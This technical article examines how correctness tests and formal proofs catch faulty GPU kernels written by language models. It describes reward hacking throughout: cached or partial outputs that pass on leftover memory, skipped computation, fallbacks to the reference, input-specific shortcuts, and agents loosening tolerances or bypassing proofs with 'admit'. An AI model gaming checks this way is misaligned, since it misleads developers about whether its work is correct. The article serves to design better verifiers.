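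Li and colleagues test every kernel on 1,000 random inputs because they found the usual five insufficient. They don't report how many kernels passed the first five inputs but failed on later ones. Ouyang and colleagues had found five inputs sufficient, since none of their 100 kernels failed on only some inputs.

Both findings can be true. When none of 100 kernels shows a fault, the true share of kernels with that fault could still be as high as 3%. A share that small is negligible when scoring a benchmark, but a training run produces many more kernels. Kevin's final run evaluated 512 kernels per step for 40 steps, or about 20,000 in all. If 1% of them had the fault, the model would have about 200 chances to learn from it.

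How much the extra inputs help depends on how often the fault shows up:

| Share of random inputs on which the kernel is wrong | Chance of passing 5 inputs | Chance of passing 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Practically 0 |
| 10% | 59% | Practically 0 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 37% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last row includes every kernel that fails only on values outside the tested range. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut would be one of them if the test inputs were all between 0 and 1.

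Testing a kernel on a thousand inputs takes little time. If the reference and the kernel each take 5 ms per input, running both on all of them takes 10 seconds, plus the time to generate the inputs. By comparison, Li and colleagues time each candidate for 30 minutes.

Their model also wrote kernels that skipped computation by storing each result under the memory address of its input. When a new input arrived at the same address, the kernel returned the old result. That result should fail any comparison with the reference, but Li and colleagues report that in a few cases it was within the tolerance of the correct one.

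Testing more inputs doesn't help catch a kernel that returns a stored answer if the correct answer barely changes between inputs. On the hinge loss, for example, the change between random draws is well within the benchmark's first tolerance, so a stored answer would almost certainly pass all 1,000 inputs.

Li and colleagues responded by changing the prompt to forbid stored results. They also added a second model that reads a kernel's code whenever the reward jumps and compares it with three similar cases from a database of known tricks.

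### Memory that already holds the answer

Baronio and colleagues made the correctness check stricter without adding test inputs. KernelBench's harness ran the reference immediately before the model's kernel. PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory and reuses it for later tensors, so the kernel's output could land in memory that still held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of its output would then pass, because the memory already held the correct values for the rest.

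Suppose the right output is 2, 4, 6, 8 and a partial kernel writes only the first two numbers. If its output tensor reuses memory that still holds the reference's output, the harness reads 2, 4, 6, 8 and accepts the kernel. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the model's kernel first. The harness then reads 2 and 4 followed by whatever was already in memory, and usually rejects the kernel.

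Even with the fix, a kernel's output on a second input could reuse memory from the reference's run on the first. The leftover values will usually be wrong for the new input, but they will pass on a task like the hinge loss. Some partial kernels also start from an output full of zeros, as the example kernel in Kevin's prompt does. On a long Softmax row, the correct values for the missing elements are so close to zero that the zeros pass in either order. Filling the output memory with NaN before the kernel runs would catch unwritten elements in the first case but not the second, where the kernel overwrites the NaN with zeros.

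Kevin's gate also gives zero to any code that contains `torch.nn.functional`, a `try` statement or a `pass` statement. Baronio and colleagues added these rules after models copied the reference implementation, called it as a fallback or inherited from it. The rules catch some kernels that comparing outputs would miss, because the outputs are correct even though the kernels don't do what the task asks.

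### Choosing tasks that a narrow test can judge

Dai and colleagues kept KernelBench's five inputs and filtered the tasks instead. They dropped tasks whose outputs were constant or numerically indistinguishable across different inputs, operators with built-in randomness, and tasks that ran for less than 1 ms or more than 100 ms. METR applied a similar filter to KernelBench itself, but Dai and colleagues applied theirs before training.

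The choice of task strongly affects which errors the tests catch. One of their printed tasks applies Softmax across three channels and then a transposed convolution. The three Softmax outputs average one third, so a kernel that replaced them with zeros would change the result far more than the tolerance allows. If the Softmax ran over 393,216 elements instead, the same replacement would pass. The task's inputs come from a normal distribution, so they would also expose a missing ReLU.

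Tests on normal random inputs can miss errors too, however. Layer normalization shifts and scales each row to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A row of 100,000 normal random values has a mean within about 0.003 of 0 and a standard deviation within about 0.002 of 1. A kernel that returned its input unchanged would therefore usually pass at a tolerance of 0.01, but it would fail if the inputs were multiplied by 3.

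CUDA Agent's final scores come from KernelBench's own tasks, where the filter doesn't apply. For each task, Dai and colleagues report the fastest passing kernel from a session of up to 200 turns. Choosing the fastest kernel makes a weak correctness test matter more. If one in 100 passing kernels were wrong, a session with 50 independent passing kernels would have a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong kernel. A wrong kernel that skipped work would probably be the fastest, and so the one reported.

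### How much a false accept earns

The reward formula determines how much one wrong kernel can distort training. Kevin's reward for a correct kernel is 0.3 plus its speedup, with no upper limit. Suppose the model writes 16 kernels for one task. One is a shortcut with a speedup of 374, eight are correct with a speedup of 1.4, and seven fail.

In Kevin's single-turn training, the algorithm subtracts the average score from each kernel's score and divides by the standard deviation. The shortcut pushes the standard deviation to about 90. After this normalization, a correct kernel scores only 0.02 higher than a failed one, so the model learns almost nothing about the difference between them. With the speedup capped at 3, the gap would be about 1.7.

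Dr. Kernel and the HIP project use this cap. CUDA Agent gives 1 for a correct kernel, 2 for one that is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 for one that also beats PyTorch's compiler by more than 5%. Dai and colleagues found that, compared with a plain speedup reward, this scheme raised the pass rate from 96.8% to 98.8% and the share of kernels faster than PyTorch's compiler from 60.4% to 96.8%. They attribute the gain to fewer outliers and less bias toward easy tasks. Under any of these caps, a shortcut that passes the correctness tests still earns the maximum reward.

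### The HIP project's audit of its own verifiers

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab tested its two verifiers as well as its kernels. One program writes sample kernels, and another runs them through the verifiers. The samples are correct, broken, or deceptive (built to look correct). Each is labeled with the expected verdict, so the lab can count false accepts and false rejects.

The text of the project's post gives neither rate and doesn't give the number of samples. That number matters because even if the verifiers rejected all of 30 deceptive kernels, the true rate of false accepts could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 kernels, the limit would be about 1%. The result also depends on which kinds of deception were sampled, since a verifier that catches every unused kernel may still miss every shortcut that works only for certain shapes.

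The post prints a kernel that would make a good addition to such an audit. The task adds a bias to the output of a transposed convolution, limits it to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a scaling factor, limits it again and divides by the same factor. The kernel's code converts the factor to a whole number. These are the results for a value of 0.9:

| Scaling factor | Correct output | Kernel's output |
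|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | NaN |

The kernel is correct for any positive integer factor, whatever the input's shape and values, so a test can expose the fault only by changing a setting of the module. The post presents this kernel as an example of good judgement about what to optimize, which fairly describes its speed strategy.

On Level 2, the share of kernels measured as correct rose from 13% after supervised training on examples to 60% after reinforcement learning. Both figures come from the project's own gate, so without the audit's rates we cannot tell how much of the rise comes from incorrect kernels that pass the gate.

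### Training one model with a narrow gate and a wide one

To measure the effect of wider tests directly, a project could train the same model twice, once with the narrower test gate and once with the wider one. The main experiments in the five projects mostly vary other things, such as the reward formula, the number of turns and the stages of training.

Liu and colleagues trained the same model with and without an extra check that the submitted code actually runs a Triton kernel. One kernel that motivated the check skipped the computation when the PyTorch module was in training mode, which is the default. Their system therefore records kernel launches, measures running time in both training and evaluation mode, and marks code that launches no kernel as incorrect.

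They scored both models with the check switched on, using the share of Level 2 kernels that were correct and faster than the reference. The model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the one trained with it kept improving and ended with a higher score. This suggests that a loose gate can stall learning, because rewarding unused kernels weakens the incentive to write working ones. But the check leaves the test inputs unchanged, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of testing more shapes, dtypes or values.

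A comparison of narrow and wide input tests would need to hold several things fixed:

- **The starting model and the tasks.** Both runs should also use the same prompt, including the shapes and dtypes a kernel must support.
- **The reference and the tolerance.** Du and colleagues found that a tighter tolerance accounted for about half of the gain from one wider test suite, so changing both at once would hide the effect of the inputs.
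- **The reward formula and the number of kernels.** A wide gate takes longer per kernel, so equal GPU time would give the narrow run more practice.
- **The final test.** It should include shapes, values and settings that neither gate used during training, because a model could adapt to the wide gate too.

The starting model also has to be good enough to write some correct kernels. Baronio and colleagues saw frequent cheating when they began with a weaker model. They explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, cheating kernels are probably the only ones that earn a reward. A wider set of tests rejects more kernels at first and could leave a weak model with almost no rewards to learn from. A poor result would then reflect scarce rewards as much as the quality of the tests.

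The comparison needs two scores for each model, one from the narrow gate and one from the final test. These invented numbers show why:

| Training gate | Kernels that pass the narrow gate | Kernels that pass the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 70% |
| Wide | 85% | 80% |

The wide run would look like a failure if judged by the narrow gate alone. The gap between the columns matters most because it shows how many of the narrow gate's passes are false accepts.

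Reinforcement learning can also give different results from one run to the next, so each gate would need several runs, and Kevin's full runs each took several days. Researchers could save time by running wide tests on kernels already saved during training, comparing those that passed the gate early with those that passed late. CUDA-L1's training keeps every successful kernel in a database, and the HIP project archives every candidate it generates. A rising share of false accepts would suggest that the model was learning to exploit the gate, but would not show how it would have behaved under a wider one.

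## What can no finite set of tests show?

Suppose a kernel is wrong on a share p of the inputs that a test suite can draw. One random input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The harness doesn't know p. It knows only that the kernel passed n times, but that is enough to put a limit on p:

1. Find the p at which n passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
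2. Take logarithms: n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a kernel passes n independent, randomly drawn tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on inputs drawn the same way is at most about 3/n, because a kernel with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

| Inputs passed | Exact limit on p | 3/n |
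|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

KernelBench's five inputs therefore rule out only kernels that are wrong on nearly half of all inputs or more. The 1,000 inputs used in CUDA-L1's training lower that threshold to 0.3%.

Five inputs can be enough to catch rare errors in some kernels, because each input is a whole tensor. If an activation kernel is wrong on one number in a million, it will produce about a thousand wrong outputs on a tensor of a billion random numbers, so p is close to 1. This may be why none of the 100 kernels that Ouyang and colleagues tested failed on only some inputs.

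### What the limit assumes

The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a kernel passes 1,000 tensors of numbers between 0 and 1, but half of the tensors its users feed it contain negative numbers. The test limits the failure rate to 0.3% on tensors like the ones it used, but sets no limit for those with negative numbers, so the kernel could fail on half of its real inputs. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, for example, has a failure rate of zero on the benchmark's inputs.

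The limit also assumes that the kernel was chosen before the test inputs were drawn. A kernel that is wrong on 45% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing five randomly drawn inputs. If a model submits 50 such kernels with independent faults, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. A training run or a long search makes far more attempts and keeps the ones that pass.

A few kernels are simple enough to test on every possible input value. An activation function computes each output from one input, and fp32 has only about 4.3 billion bit patterns, so a harness can try them all with 17 GB of data. A kernel that also checks the tensor's shape could still behave differently at other shapes. Softmax can't be tested this way, because the number of possible rows of 393,216 fp32 elements has about 3.8 million digits.

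Martínez and Sorensen point out that someone could easily write a Softmax kernel that works normally until its input contains particular hidden values, then runs different code. Suppose the trigger is four chosen numbers in the first four positions, and each number has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there. Then the probability p that a random test sets off the trigger is below 10⁻²⁴, and even a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it.

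### Faults that depend on timing or leftover memory

Some kernels give different answers on the same input, depending on which thread runs first or what an earlier program left in memory. Wafer's 104× kernel, for example, returned garbage from uninitialized memory.

Wafer calculated that the matrix multiplication alone needs about 34 billion operations, so finishing in 0.020 ms would take 1.7 quadrillion operations a second. Wafer put this at roughly 1,000 times the chip's peak. AMD lists a peak of about 163 trillion operations a second for the MI300X, so the required speed is impossible, but the true ratio is nearer 10, or 20 if multiplications and additions are counted separately.

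The repeat-run check that Wafer added afterwards needed no extra runs, because the harness already ran each kernel several times to detect timing tricks and discarded the outputs. Wafer also clears the GPU's cached memory between timing runs, because unchanged leftover data would make the garbage output look consistent. ROCm 7, AMD's newer software, blocks the kernel from launching.

The formula for missed faults also applies to repeated runs, where p is the share of runs that go wrong. If a race corrupts one run in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that ten runs will all be correct. Seeing at least one corrupted run with 95% probability takes about 3,000 runs, or only 15 seconds at 5 ms per run.

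Test runs sample only the timings that occur on one GPU with one version of its software. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an fp16 matrix multiplication of about 300 lines. Each group of 32 threads copies a slice of the two matrices into shared memory, multiplies it, and copies the next slice over it. A barrier has to stop threads from overwriting a slice that others are still reading. Without the barrier, the threads on a given GPU may still happen to finish reading before the slice is overwritten every time, so the kernel can pass every test there. PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language, doesn't guarantee that order.

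*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes an fp16 sigmoid kernel, written by GPT-4.1, with a race that depends on the input size. Each thread handles four elements, and separate code handles the leftovers. The paper reports that when the length isn't a multiple of four, several blocks write the same leftover element. The kernel passed its unit tests, and NVIDIA's Racecheck didn't flag the race.

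In the printed code, however, each block starts at a leftover position one block size after the previous block's. There are at most three leftovers, so two blocks can collide only if a block has one or two threads, which would be unusual. Even then, both would write the same correct number. A test that compares outputs would probably never fail, and most users wouldn't need it to. A proof of safety can find such a race because it has to consider every block size its conditions allow.

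### Tests that a model can learn

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the four transforms in *KernelBench-Verified* are predictable because they never change. The paper and its code are public, so later models may see them in training. A harness could draw a new multiplier for each evaluation, but a model could still learn that the test only rescales the standard inputs.

They also warn about *feedback*, the test results that a model sees between attempts. Suppose a harness reports that a ReLU shortcut passed on three transforms and failed on the negated inputs. The model can remove the shortcut or add a second one for tensors that start with a negative number. Either change passes the next test. The 3/n limit no longer applies, because the model has fitted the kernel to the inputs used to test it.

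Reporting only an overall pass or fail reveals less than detailed feedback, but a model with many attempts can still learn from it. A safer harness gives detailed feedback on one set of inputs and bases the final decision on a second set that it never reports on. This makes debugging harder for an honest model, because the harness doesn't explain failures on the second set.

### An audit of 453 fast kernels

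Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judge 453 kernels that had passed all four transforms and still beat the faster PyTorch baseline. They overruled the models about fixed-size kernels, and the audit also found wrong kernels that their own tests had accepted.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both models flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
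| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Two of the six were the fixed-size kernels. The researchers reviewed the other four (0.9% of the total) by hand and classed them as genuine shortcuts.

| Task | Model | Speedup | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Uses the target for the row instead of the column |
| Cumulative product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stops when the running product reaches zero and leaves the rest of the row as zeros |
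| NetVLAD, which summarizes image features | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Divides by a constant instead of the vector's actual length |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 | Starts from zeros instead of random numbers |

The four differ in how wrong they are. Once a cumulative product is exactly zero, multiplying by any finite number leaves it at zero, so GPT-5.5's kernel goes wrong only if an infinity or NaN comes later in the row. Claude Sonnet 4.6's claim that the kernel would also fail on inputs of 1 or more is based on a misreading of the loop. The LSTM reference draws a random starting state, so its output varies slightly between runs. Zhang and colleagues call that case borderline.

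The NetVLAD kernel is correct only if the whole vector has length √32, which it does when each of its 32 groups of numbers has length 1. If one group were all zeros, the true length would be √31 and the kernel's outputs would be 1.6% too small. A typical output is about 0.008, so the error would be about 0.0001. The suite's tolerance is 0.001, so the kernel would probably pass even on an input that triggers the error.

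The 0.9% is also probably too low, because it counts only kernels that both models flagged. The researchers report that the eight kernels flagged only by Claude simplify transposed convolutions incorrectly, with errors that happen to stay within the tolerance. Adding them gives 12 kernels, or 2.6%. Most of the 34 kernels flagged by GPT-5.5 differ from the reference on NaN or other edge cases, so whether they count depends on the input contract. Both models could also have missed the same fault.

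The four shortcuts disappeared when Zhang and colleagues hid the test inputs and their sizes from the models. The new prompt kept the PyTorch class and described the shapes only by name, such as batch size and sequence length. But they did not generate new kernels from the original prompt for comparison, and some of those might have been correct too. The hinge-loss error looks like an ordinary indexing mistake that a model could avoid on a second attempt. They applied the method to only these four tasks, because someone has to write the shape descriptions by hand.

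### What general fuzzers find

A *fuzzer* is a program that automatically generates many test inputs and checks for failures. Sarkar cites a benchmarking study by Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang in which seven fuzzers for deep-learning libraries together found only 6.5% of real-world bugs.

The 6.5% is the share of known library bugs that the fuzzers rediscover, so it isn't an estimate of how often a test suite catches faults in a new kernel. The fuzzers call the libraries' public functions, and none of them targets CUDA or Triton code. They also have a harder task than a correctness gate, which tests a single kernel and can compare it with a PyTorch reference. The figure does show that generating many inputs isn't enough to find most bugs.

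Many fuzzers run the same function on the CPU and the GPU and compare the results, so they can't detect an error that both share. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares seven libraries with each other. Its tool, XAMT, matched 2,563 functions across the libraries and found 72 reproducible cases, including 4 crashes. Developers have confirmed 25 of the cases and fixed 23 of those. Duan and colleagues re-ran 50 of the cases on both CPU and GPU, and the results never differed between the two.

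The 50 cases were chosen because the libraries disagreed on them, so the result doesn't show how many bugs a CPU–GPU comparison would miss overall. If a kernel replaces a PyTorch operator, users may also expect it to reproduce PyTorch's errors.

### Proving a kernel correct

A *formal proof* covers every input that meets its stated conditions. A program called a verifier checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

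Martínez and Sorensen use Kuiper, a framework for writing GPU kernels together with their proofs. Its matrix multiplication works like this:

1. Each thread may read both input matrices and owns one cell of the output.
2. The kernel's *specification* requires that cell to end up holding the right sum of products.
3. An *invariant* describes the loop: after l steps, the running total equals the sum of the first l products. The verifier checks that this is true at the start and that each step keeps it true.
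4. A further proof shows that the threads together fill the whole output.

The fourth step would fail for the first section's kernel, which leaves 576 elements of a 1000 × 1000 output unwritten. Kuiper can also leave the dtype and memory layout unspecified, so one proof can cover many dtypes and layouts. It then translates the verified kernel into CUDA.

With this method, Martínez and Sorensen had Claude models write verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's Level 1 tasks. According to the paper's text, 14 have an exact specification, which fully determines the floating-point result, and 86 have an approximate one. The appendix marks 22 as exact, including operations such as max pooling, which only compare numbers and never round them.

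ProofWright, a system by Chatterjee and colleagues, verifies CUDA code that a model has already written. Language models annotate the code with which thread may read or write each memory location. A verifier called VerCors then checks that no two threads can conflict and that no thread reaches outside its arrays. A wrong annotation makes the check fail, so it can't make an unsafe kernel pass.

ProofWright proved memory safety and freedom from races for 74% of Level 1 kernels, averaging about three minutes per kernel. It proved that the kernel computes the same function as the PyTorch task for only 14%, all of them elementwise operations. The remaining kernels may still be correct, since VerCors can't verify every correct program.

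*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes Volta, which checks whether two kernels compute the same thing and rules out races and deadlocks. Volta rejects kernels with complicated control flow or array indices it can't determine before the kernel runs.

Two systems from late 2026 go further. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* translates both the PyTorch task and the CUDA kernel into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It reasons about actual fp32 arithmetic and uses VerCors to verify safety. LARK proves that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference and has no races. It verified nine of ten kernels from open-source software for serving language models and found a race in the tenth.

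| System | What it verified | How it treats rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper | 100 of 100 Level 1 tasks | Exactly for simple operations, otherwise ignored |
| ProofWright | Safety for 74% of Level 1 kernels, equivalence for 14% | Ignored |
| Volta | Kernels with simple control flow | Doesn't follow fp32 rounding exactly |
| *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* | 22 of 30 tasks with Claude Opus 5, 11 of 30 with GPT-5.6 Terra | Exact fp32, but functions such as exp are left undefined |
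| LARK | 9 of 10 production kernels, 15 of 17 benchmark tasks | Ignored |

The counts are not comparable, because the systems prove different things about different kernels.

### What a proof leaves open

Most of these proofs don't limit rounding error. Kuiper's approximate specification requires only that a kernel would be correct if its arithmetic were exact. Martínez and Sorensen found that a plain sum and a compensated sum both meet it, although the plain sum differed from PyTorch's answer by 53.5 on the matrix-vector task. A bf16 kernel whose running total stops growing at 256 would presumably also meet this specification. Kernels proved correct this way still need numerical tests with long sums and large values.

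Exact fp32 proofs, by contrast, can reject harmless kernels. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU step that returned −0.0 for an input of −0.0, while the reference returns +0.0, so the checker rejected it. Most tests treat the two zeros as equal, and few users would care about the difference. A later version matched the reference on every input, but the checker rejected it too because the proof tools couldn't prove the match. If a speedup reward required such a proof, it would favor kernels that are easy to verify.

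A proof also shows only that a kernel meets its specification, which, like a reference, can contain the same mistake as the kernel. Martínez and Sorensen have a person review the specifications, which are short and can be shared by many kernels. The Lean system translates the PyTorch code with a fixed program, so the model that writes the kernel cannot change what counts as correct.

Users have to trust the tools as well. Kuiper relies on its verifier, its translation into CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and a model of the hardware, and bugs have turned up in such tools before. A few technical proofs in Kuiper are still missing, so the verifier assumes those statements are true. LARK treats GPU memory as unlimited and doesn't guarantee that a kernel stays inside its arrays, so it might have missed the fault in Wafer's kernel, which requested too much shared memory.

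Martínez and Sorensen still had to plan the shared building blocks, help the agents when they got stuck and review every kernel. The resulting kernels are slower than expert-written CUDA. A system that rewards speed needs proofs for fast kernels, which tend to be the hardest to verify.

The agents sometimes tried to avoid the proofs. Early on, they submitted Python code that called the PyTorch reference, CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, and their own test programs with looser tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen banned these tricks in the instructions and required every solution to run KernelBench's original check. They also scanned the code for commands such as `admit`, which tells the verifier to accept a statement without proof. They still had a person check each solution before accepting it.

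### Tests written after reading the kernel

Zhang and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs fewer resources, in which a language model reads each kernel, predicts how it might fail and writes inputs to test for those failures. For example, if the code returns its input whenever the tensor has exactly 4,096 rows, the model can try negative numbers at that size. Zhu and colleagues built the test cases for their 31% estimate in a similar way, although they reused cases from a few kernels on all the others.

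This approach needs no formal specification and works on any kernel that runs. Anyone can confirm a failure by running the input and comparing the outputs. But a pass doesn't support the 3/n limit, because the inputs aren't random draws. It shows only that the model's search found no fault. The table lists how each approach should handle different faults, based on how it works.

| Fault | Random tests | Tests written after reading the kernel | Formal proof |
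|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 1% of inputs | 1,000 inputs almost always find it | Likely to find it | Finds it |
| Wrong only on a hidden trigger value | Practically never find it | Find it if the reader notices the trigger | Finds it |
| Missing barrier that does no harm on the test GPU | Miss it | The reader may notice, but no input will show it | Finds it if the proof covers races |
| Too much rounding error | Find it if the inputs include long sums | Likely to find it | Misses it in systems that ignore rounding |
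| Reference or specification has the same mistake | Miss it | Miss it, unless the reader questions the reference | Misses it |

Testing and proof can also work together. A proof attempt may fail because the kernel is wrong or because the prover is too limited to verify it. An input on which the kernel and the reference give clearly different outputs proves that the kernel is wrong. If nobody can find one, it remains unknown whether the kernel is correct.
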